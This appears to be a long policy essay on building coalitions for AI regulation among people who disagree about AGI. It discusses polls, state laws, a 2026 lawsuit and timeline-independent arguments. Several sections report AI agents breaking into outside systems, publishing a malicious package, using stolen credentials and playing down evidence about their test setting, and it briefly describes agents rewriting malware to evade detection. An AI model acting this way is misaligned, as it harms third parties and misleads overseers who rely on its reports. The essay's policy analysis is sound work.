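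The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that existential risk became the main concern in 2023, often drawing attention away from passing new laws and enforcing old ones. Most of the safety work that followed was voluntary and led by industry. The US and British governments' AI safety institutes, for example, developed many of their testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* similarly connects talk of existential risk with efforts to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Elsewhere, AlgorithmWatch says that it takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making AGI the sole focus.

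The argument combines two claims. The first is that attention is limited, so time spent on AGI leaves less for other problems. The second is that attention to AGI produces weak rules that suit the companies.

The institute's own history of a California bill complicates the second claim. SB 1047 would have required the largest AI companies to provide documentation and reviews for a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the industry fought it hard, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If fear of advanced AI reliably led to rules that companies like, the companies should have welcomed this bill. The institute argues that they were happy to talk about safety until somebody tried to make it compulsory. That may well be true, but in that case the fears did produce a serious attempt at regulation, and the companies' lobbying stopped it.

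### What 10,800 people did with the warnings

The claim about limited attention is easier to test, at least among the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and used opt-in samples balanced for gender and ideology in all three experiments.

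Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

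The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with reading no headlines. A dash means the study did not use that measure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
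| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If existential warnings distracted people, the numbers in the bottom three rows should be negative. Five of the six are positive, though only the 0.18 in Study 1 remains statistically significant after adjusting for the large number of tests. The sixth, a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, just missed significance after the same adjustment (*p* = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check such results, and the fall did not recur. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points for the 0.11 in Study 3, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. People also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

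This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It can't show what years of such headlines would do, and it shows very little about legislators. A survey respondent can rate two dangers 9 out of 10 without choosing between them, but a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend that morning on biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

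In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post, overstates this finding when it cites the study as showing that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Researchers could test the claim on legislators by counting hearings, bills and enforcement actions on a subject such as hiring discrimination before and after a surge of interest in AGI. But a big AI story might increase attention to every AI problem at once, which would hide any competition between them.

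### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

People who disagree about AGI can avoid competing for attention if they ask for the same thing. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that they use an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement in which the parties settle on a rule without resolving their disagreement about the reasons for it. The paper cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one achievement of this approach.

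They give two conditions for using it. The underlying disagreement must be intractable, meaning that nobody is likely to settle it soon or that there isn't time to argue it through, and the parties must share an urgent practical problem. The dispute over AGI still meets the first condition, even after OpenAI's president announced that he thought AGI had arrived, because people who define AGI differently can look at the same model and reach opposite conclusions. This year's break-ins by AI agents make the second condition easier to meet than it was in 2021.

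Stix and Maas support their case with history. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete policy goals, and their work helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. In nanotechnology, by contrast, Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. In 2003 Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued bitterly in public about whether machines could ever assemble products molecule by molecule. Their argument closely parallels the one over AGI, because it was also about whether a powerful future technology was possible.

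For AI, they suggest joint work on military uses, disinformation, manipulation of citizens, and norms for publishing research that people could misuse. Limits on manipulation, for example, would serve both people worried about the present, who might want them because companies already exploit personal data, and people worried about the long term, who might fear that a government could use the same tools to fix its values in place for centuries.

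Stix and Maas describe three ways such agreements can fail. The agreements can be brittle, because the parties never worked out where they disagree and may find out suddenly when the technology changes. They can cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They can also be agreements on wording alone. The statement "Developers should ensure responsible AI development" does not commit anyone to any action, while a certification scheme with named safety tests does.

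Even the word "certification" can mislead. The AI Now Institute describes another California bill, SB 813, under which AI companies could certify their own models as safe and use the certificate to protect themselves from lawsuits. Someone who had agreed to support "certification" might strongly oppose that bill.

Ordinary bargaining can break an agreement, as the model of support shows. Suppose Joel, who thinks AGI is hype, and Ines, who gives it a 50% chance, both support a law that requires companies to test their AI. Joel values the law at 3 because it would have exposed the faults in his hospital's system. Ines thinks tests of today's products are mostly red tape, so her *a* is −1. But her *b* is 20, so she values the law at −1 + 0.5 × 20 = 9.

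To win more votes, the sponsors exempt all but the few most powerful models. The law no longer covers the hospital's system, so Joel's *a* falls to −1 and he drops out. Ines still values the law at 9. If the sponsors had instead kept the accuracy tests and removed the tests for loss of control, Ines's *b* would have fallen to zero and she would have dropped out. The numbers are invented, but both kinds of amendment are common, so a coalition like this needs to agree early on which parts of a bill each side needs.

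### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* reports that the Senate rejected it in July by 99 votes to 1, after an "uproar" from advocates in the states. Republican leaders tried again later in the year and failed. President Trump then signed an order telling David Sacks and the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework, according to Toscano and Stone's *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (2026).

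The opponents of the moratorium had little in common. Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, defended state laws as a response to "real and present harms". The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, repeatedly warned against overriding state laws. Toscano and Stone, who wrote for the institute, are mainly concerned with children, families and jobs. They mention AGI to explain why they asked voters about losing work within two years, since some people expect AGI before 2028. The AI Now Institute calls AGI a myth. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has described AI as geniuses in a data centre, opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times*.

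People who wanted states to regulate chatbots for children and people who wanted states to regulate superintelligence had the same reason to keep the states free to act. They only needed senators to vote no, so they did not have to settle the question of AGI.

Amodei and the AI Now Institute disagreed about what Congress should pass instead of the moratorium. Amodei proposed a federal standard based on transparency. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), the institute's leaders welcomed his opposition to the moratorium but warned that a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws would be as harmful as none. They agreed with him that companies should disclose more, but they also wanted outright bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before and after release, limits on collecting personal data, and stronger antitrust enforcement.

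They had the precedent of facial recognition in mind. In 2019, as demands for bans on the technology grew, several technology companies began to say they favoured regulation. With Microsoft's support, Washington state eventually passed a law that made audits optional and did not ban police from using facial recognition.

This was mainly a dispute about how strict the law should be and who should write it. The institute's leaders rejected Amodei's proposal because they thought it too weak, not because he believes in AGI. Beliefs about AGI may still have contributed, since someone who expects AGI within two years has a reason to accept a modest law now instead of waiting for a better one.

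By April 2026, Public Citizen was using evidence from groups whose fears go well beyond its usual subjects. Its *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites polls by the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute alongside polls about deepfakes and children's chatbots. It also cites a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, in which 57% of Americans opposed using a military spending bill to stop states from regulating AI.

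### California's frontier AI law

SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, tested these alliances harder. Anthropic's chief executive fears advanced AI, but the AI Now Institute recounts that the company first opposed the bill, then wrote to Governor Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain. The institute, which calls AGI a myth, criticised the industry for resisting the bill.

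Doubt about AGI does not appear to have been the main obstacle to the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress told Newsom they were worried about California's "innovation economy". Their letter illustrates why hype critics and believers in AGI both struggled to get the bill through, since an argument about innovation works equally well against a law to prevent catastrophes and a law to protect consumers.

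After the veto, a group of experts produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It recommended principles based on "trust but verify" and took no position on any bill. California later adopted SB 53, and New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, both laws protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents and publish transparency reports with risk assessments.

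People can support most of these rules without expecting AGI. A whistleblower might reveal that a model helped testers design a weapon, or that the company lied about the model's accuracy. The laws also give hype critics some of the transparency they asked for in 2023. Gebru and colleagues also wanted companies to disclose their training data, which these laws don't require, though the EU's AI Act requires a summary.

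Brennan and her colleagues had called disclosure necessary but "far from enough" months before. A person who expects AGI by 2030 could agree, since a company can publish an alarming risk assessment and release the model anyway. But the institute would also want to address data collection and antitrust, while the person who expects AGI would probably want a power to stop dangerous models.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

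On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The four are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes them as online safety and consumer groups. The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems.

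The plaintiffs take AGI seriously. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind paper that says AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might "permanently destroy humanity". It also quotes similar warnings from the heads of the companies being sued and comments that "Defendants are not wrong". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs ask the court to treat recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence as unlawful. As of the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

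This was a change of emphasis for Public Citizen. In 2023 its president, Robert Weissman, wrote that stories of AI putting its own needs first "can't be dismissed out of hand", but that other threats were more immediate and much more certain (Weissman, *The Risks of AI and What We Can Do*, 2023). According to Common Dreams, a report the group published that year dealt with lying chatbots, fake videos and voice-cloning fraud. As late as December 2025, Branch testified for Public Citizen before a House committee that the only real question was whom the technology would serve (Branch, 2025).

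Public Citizen never claimed that AGI was impossible, so it could join the suit without abandoning a belief. It also did not fully endorse the views of the executives it quotes. In a message to supporters that Sommer (2026) reposted, the group argues that "even leaving aside some of the CEO's most grandiose claims", AI systems have already bypassed safeguards and entered other people's computers. The complaint lists examples from this year, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a supporter who thinks AGI is decades away can accept all of them.

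But present harms alone make a weaker case for freezing all work on more advanced models. A court could respond to a false police report by ordering better safeguards instead. The freeze makes most sense if more advanced models would be much more dangerous, so the plaintiffs need the executives' warnings to be at least partly true. Firm critics of AI hype will find that hard to accept, because it means trusting the people they accuse of exaggerating.

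Several states have also combined present harms with fears about future AI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They asked for financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Florida sued in June over harm to children, and in September it asked for a ban on new OpenAI models without outside oversight. These cases are a small piece of evidence against the distraction argument, because the officials sought limits on self-improving or more advanced AI while still pursuing claims over present harms.

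### Has doubt weakened these coalitions?

In 2023, doubt about AGI kept people who agreed on some policies from working together. Gebru and colleagues agreed with the pause letter that companies should watermark synthetic media and that unelected technology leaders should not make the most important decisions. They still criticized the letter because its main justification was a danger they thought imaginary. The letter's sponsors might have gained their support by asking only for watermarking, but they would have had to give up the pause.

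In the later cases, doubt seems to have affected what the allies asked for more than whether they could work together. Each could oppose the moratorium for its own reasons. The state laws rely on reporting and disclosure, which both sides can use, although industry opposition probably did more than doubt about AGI to keep those laws modest. The plaintiffs in the 2026 lawsuit seek something far stricter than a six-month pause, and Public Citizen could join partly because it no longer had to rely on predictions alone.

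These cases probably make cooperation look easier than it is, because alliances that never form leave few records. The lawsuit also brought in a group that had always been open to the more frightening scenarios. Neither the AI Now Institute nor Gebru and colleagues are among the plaintiffs, though they may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to AGI.

If the plaintiffs win, they will have to decide what should end the freeze. Public Citizen's message calls for a pause until enforceable safety standards are in place. Someone who joined the campaign over hacking and false police reports might be satisfied once companies met those standards, but someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence would want the freeze to continue. The two would then have to argue about AGI, which they had put off doing.

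## Arguments for regulation that do not depend on timelines

Public Citizen tried to make part of its case for a freeze without relying on what AI executives predict. Supporters of regulation have at least six arguments that hold whether AGI comes soon, late or never. These arguments rest on different premises and justify different rules.

| Argument | Main premises | Rules it can justify |
|---|---|---|
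| Harm already seen | AI agents have broken into outside systems, and the causes remain | Incident reporting, containment standards for tests, liability |
| Misuse by people | AI makes attackers faster or more skilled, and developers can catch some of them | Monitoring for misuse, security testing |
| Comparison with medicines | A product can do serious harm, and tests before release can reveal it | Independent testing, approval before release |
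| Distrust of companies | Companies gain from releasing products quickly, and outsiders cannot check their safety claims | Outside audits, disclosure, whistleblower protection |
| Resilience | Some attacks and accidents will happen anyway, and preparation limits the damage | Early warning systems, better cyber defences |
| Tested capabilities | Nobody knows which abilities AI will gain, but tests can detect them in time | Limits that apply only once a model reaches a set level |

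### Harm already seen

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

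Anthropic has found four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

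These cases support a new rule only if similar incidents would also keep happening without it. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An opponent of regulation could argue that companies only need to fix their test environments, and have every reason to do so. However, when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, two newer models still took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, but the result suggests that another configuration error could also lead to a break-in.

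Governments can't respond to incidents they never hear about. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to report some of them, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this requirement has important limits. It cites two more examples of the risk of underreporting: the June breach of an Australian government health portal and a May incident involving RubyGems, another software library.

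Someone certain that AGI is impossible can accept all of this. But the argument justifies rules only in proportion to the damage so far, and none of these break-ins was a catastrophe.

### Misuse by people

The Quinnipiac University Poll found that more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents, and the argument from misuse also requires less speculation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit copying, the people behind these operations used Anthropic's less capable models.

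One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software. If the products detected it, the agents rewrote the software until they no longer did. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective breached a software company and took data from about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says these were its most notable cases, not typical ones, and it's hard to know how much of the damage skilled hackers would have done without AI.

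Misuse is a better argument for some rules than for others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan object that limits on releasing models restrict the companies that make a tool, not the criminals who abuse it. Such limits can also keep the tool from defenders, who need it to find flaws in their systems. Because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, a limit on release may not keep a capability from criminals for long. These objections are much weaker against a rule that requires companies to look for misuse and report it.

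### The comparison with medicines

A new headache pill needs official approval even though it poses no catastrophic risk. Supporters of AI testing say that AI should meet the same standard, and the public seems to agree. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 73% of Americans wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a formal review "like new drugs" and a lighter approach, 68% chose the review and 20% chose the lighter approach.

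The comparison may add little to that support, because 65% of respondents supported a formal review when the same poll asked whether they supported or opposed one, and the three-point difference is within the margin of error.

The comparison is also weak because a drug trial measures what one substance does to people with a particular illness, whereas people can use an AI model for almost anything. Anthropic tests its models extensively before release, but those tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as in its incidents. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

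A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face and PyPI break-ins, which happened during testing. Drug companies usually need permission before they try a new drug on people, so AI rules modeled closely on drug regulation would set conditions for testing powerful AI as well as for selling it.

The most common objection is economic. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, warns that licensing could become a "competitive moat" that protects established companies from new ones. That is a reasonable worry about any approval system, and the answer doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Legislators could reduce the problem by exempting small developers, though their models may also be dangerous.

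### Distrust of company self-regulation

In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But many people don't trust the government much either. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people would most trust independent experts from outside both government and the industry to regulate AI. Distrust is therefore a better argument for outside audits than for a powerful new government department.

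Anthropic's incidents show why outside checks can help even when a company is trying to be open. In July it called the cases it had found closer to operational failures, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a closer look, it concluded that the models had played down strong evidence to the contrary and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' account. Its first search had also missed an incident. Anthropic found the records that led it to that incident while preparing material for METR, which is now investigating independently.

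The same history counts against the most cynical version of the argument, since Anthropic published its corrections and invited METR in. But Anthropic did both voluntarily, and another company could choose not to.

The argument from distrust also appeals to people who think AGI is hype. Someone like Joel would want an outsider to check a company's claims about accuracy as well as safety.

### Building resilience

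Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They call three of their four groups of resilience measures "no regret" policies because they would help whatever happens to AI. These policies include protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, requiring transparency from the developers of high-stakes systems, and protecting whistleblowers.

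The fourth group of resilience measures is risky if Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is wrong. It includes promoting competition and releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. They think this would prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but accept that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. So a person's views on AGI still matter when they choose between resilience measures.

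Resilience measures can also target parts of the problem outside AI models. Making a biological weapon takes materials and equipment as well as instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully, which would also help against an attacker who learned everything from textbooks.

People with very different forecasts can agree on some policies. dkalish describes a 2025 debate in which Kapoor and Eli Lifland, who thought superintelligence might be only a few years away, both wanted more transparency about what models can do and a government better able to handle disruption. The public also supports some of the measures. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported whistleblower protection.

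Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little so far to build resilience. Building it requires money and cooperation from many agencies, while restricting AI companies requires fewer people to act and puts most of the burden on the firms that created the risk.

### Rules that wait for a tested capability

People who disagree about whether AI will ever gain a dangerous capability can still agree on what to do if it does. For example, a law could require strict security for any model that passes a test of its ability to break into well-defended networks. Someone who thinks no model will ever pass should expect the security requirement never to apply, leaving testing as the law's only cost.

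The law's value then depends on how well the tests detect dangerous models. If they miss half of them, the law loses about half of its value to people who expect such models, and it may also make everyone else feel safer than they are. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities, which makes clear thresholds hard to set. Anthropic's experience suggests the same.

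Timing is also a problem, because a developer can test a model properly only after training at least an early version of it, and by then copies exist. Barnett points out that the files of the best downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and that nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. Legislators could lower the trigger so that the rules take effect well before a model becomes dangerous, but the rules would then be more likely to cover useful products that will never become dangerous, which would give doubters a reason to object.

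### Which messages people choose

Public support for a rule does not show which arguments for it people find compelling, and so far few researchers have compared the arguments directly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so a typical respondent saw every message three or four times.

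Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to misuse by people, did modestly and ranked in between.

The Future of Life Institute's poll from the same month seems to contradict this. The reasons not to develop advanced AI that respondents rated highest concerned human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. Both results can be right, because a person may think extinction is the best reason not to build superhuman AI and still find a message about their children's safety more compelling. The institute's descriptions of superhuman AI probably also made extinction seem less remote.

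These forced choices also measure only relative appeal, so a message can finish last even if people find it convincing. Trippenbach and several co-authors work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI. Their study did not test arguments based on the 2026 incidents, the comparison with medicines or distrust of companies. A warning about jobs may still depend on timelines, because someone who thinks AI will never be good enough to replace accountants has little reason to worry about them losing their jobs.

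### Popularity and persuasion

The message that most people agree with in a poll may not be the one that most increases support for regulation. Suppose 85% of people agree with a message about hacking, but support for a testing law is 70% whether or not they have read it. Suppose a second message, about extinction, appeals to only 40% but raises support for the law to 75%.

An experiment by AI Impacts shows that people can find an argument compelling without being persuaded by it. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similar outcome, read an argument, rated how compelling it was, and then gave a new estimate. In the first survey, they were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, often after rating the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts now thinks this happened because it had listed counterarguments under each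 argument, but the ratings alone would still have made the arguments look persuasive.

The best evidence on the 2026 incidents comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In the July round, participants supported six policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This is close to what the timeline-independent arguments would lead us to expect.

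The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that catastrophe was possible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard about. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

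These were small groups without a control group, and the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the effect is real, though, the argument may not be fully independent of timelines. The break-in is a reason to want incident reporting even if AI never improves, but it also made people take more seriously the possibility that AI could one day threaten humanity. Some of the support for incident reporting may come from that change in expectations.

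### A caution from climate research

Climate campaigners have tried something similar with people who reject their main premise. *Promoting pro-environmental action in climate change deniers* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2012) found that, among 155 people who denied man-made climate change, those who thought environmental action would make society more caring or more technologically advanced were more willing to take it. In an experiment with 347 people, texts about those benefits increased willingness to act more than a text about avoiding the risks of climate change did.

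*Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two American experiments, parts of which were designed to be very similar. The 1,664 participants each read a case for climate policy based on climate risk, economic benefits, a stronger community or better health. Which text they read made no significant difference to their support for policy or willingness to act, either overall or among sceptics. In the first experiment, the arguments not based on climate risk may have reduced support for policy among people who did not think climate change was serious, but that could easily be chance.

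The study divided 1,664 people among several texts, so each group was too small to rule out small effects. Still, the result is a serious reason to doubt that a new argument would win over many AGI doubters. Bernauer and McGrath suggest that most people had already heard so many claims about climate change that one more text could not sway them.

This is less true of AI, where many people have weak opinions and, as in the focus groups, have not heard of major events. The arguments also differ. Green jobs are a side benefit of a policy meant for something else, but a containment rule is meant to prevent break-ins by AI agents, so someone who doubts AGI can support the rule for its main purpose.

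Bernauer and McGrath also found that a considerable share of people who did not think climate change was a serious problem still supported government action on it. If people who doubt AGI is possible are similar, many of them may already support AI safety regulation.

### Can these arguments support costly rules?

The main objection to timeline-independent arguments is that they can justify only rules that would be worth having even if AGI never arrives. On this view, they can support incident reports and audits but not a long pause, whose drawbacks are too great unless something like AGI is coming. People who want a pause would still have to argue about AGI.

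Kapoor and Narayanan make a strong case that a restriction needs more justification if it is based on harm that has not yet happened, if it falls on people who are not responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses the normal process of making laws. They also reject the usual way of justifying costly precautions, which is to multiply the chance of a disaster by its size. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but there are no past AI takeovers to base an estimate on, and experts' guesses differ enormously. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

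The objection is mostly right about a pause, but arguments that don't depend on timelines can sometimes support expensive rules. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people, and in the United States the grounding lasted about 20 months. It cost billions of dollars, and the case for it required no forecast about the future of aviation. If AI agents caused deaths on that scale, the harm already seen could justify taking a whole class of models out of use. Break-ins by AI agents have not caused harm close to that scale so far.

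Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument is also compatible with many laws. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, points out that the argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

### The reply from insurance

Supporters of precaution often compare it to insurance. Suppose a family owns a $300,000 house with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in any year. Their average loss is $300 a year, but they may sensibly pay $500 a year for insurance, because losing the house would ruin them. In the same way, a society could give up more than the average loss to avoid a disaster that it thinks unlikely.

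This reply lowers how likely a person must think AGI is before they support a costly rule, but they must still think it is possible. A family that knew its house could not burn would not buy fire insurance at any price. The reply therefore works on people with the long-timeline view and many who hold the hype view, but not on someone who is certain that AGI is impossible, unless they fear a disaster from less capable AI.

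The argument for regulation as insurance is weaker for a pause than for less burdensome measures, because a pause would require giving up a great deal and nobody knows how likely the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of losing control of AI to that of an asteroid, YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That estimate reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones soon settled whether it would hit. They think research could similarly show whether the AI risk is real, which is a reason to fund that research before adopting drastic protections.

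But waiting for better measurements of an asteroid makes sense only if there will still be time to deflect it afterwards.

### The reply from keeping options open

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, applies this point to governments. If they one day decide that they have to restrain AI development, they may no longer be able to. Training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But chips are spreading to places where nobody tracks them, and better methods reduce the number that developers need by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years.

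Other changes would be even harder to reverse. Once a dangerous model exists, a few chips are enough to run a copy. Businesses and armies may also come to depend on AI so heavily that restraint becomes politically impossible. Barnett sees no clear way for a government to know it is about to pass a point of no return, and so recommends acting early. Proposed steps include locating existing chips, developing ways to monitor their use, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and starting talks between the United States and China.

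Someone who opposes a pause might still support such steps. In the earlier example, a pause cost 8 and brought a benefit of 40 if AGI was coming, so a person who gave AGI a 10% chance opposed it. Suppose the steps cost 0.5, and that without them the government has a 50% chance of losing the ability to pause later. If AGI is coming, a later pause will be worth 40 − 8 = 32. The steps are then worth 0.10 × 0.5 × 32 = 1.6 to this person, more than three times their cost. Anyone who gives AGI at least about a 3% chance should support them. If the government had only a 50% chance of recognising the danger in time, the threshold would rise to about 6%.

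So this reply also requires some probability of danger, though less than a pause does, and the danger doesn't have to come from AGI. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, help develop a model that could, or do either after modification. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible but fears that AI will help terrorists build a biological weapon has a reason to keep the option of restraint. Someone who expects neither danger would support only the steps that have other uses, such as incident reporting.

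*Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for building up governments' capacity to regulate AI, but its case depends more on timelines. It assumes, without argument, that there is a "real possibility" of transformative AI (AI at least as important as the industrial revolution) within the next ten years. It adds that the necessary institutions will take years to build, but someone confident that transformative AI is at least 40 years away could accept that and still see no reason to begin now.

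Kapoor and Narayanan would probably dispute that Barnett's steps have little downside. Barnett would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, having them rent computing power from large data centres instead, and would keep chip manufacturing in few hands. That would make AI easier to control, but it would concentrate power as Kapoor and Narayanan fear. They agree with Barnett that controls on AI weaken as methods improve and spread, but they would use the remaining time to prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available, while Barnett would use it to keep the option of preventing them.

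Whether it is better to control AI developers or strengthen defences depends partly on the kind of danger. If the main threat is thousands of criminals with hacking tools, controls on the largest developers will soon stop helping, and hospitals and power companies will need better defences. Those defences may not be enough against a single system that nobody can control, so a government would also need some way to stop anyone from building it. Someone who is sure that such a system is impossible has no reason to support measures to prevent it, but may have good reasons to support better defences against criminals.
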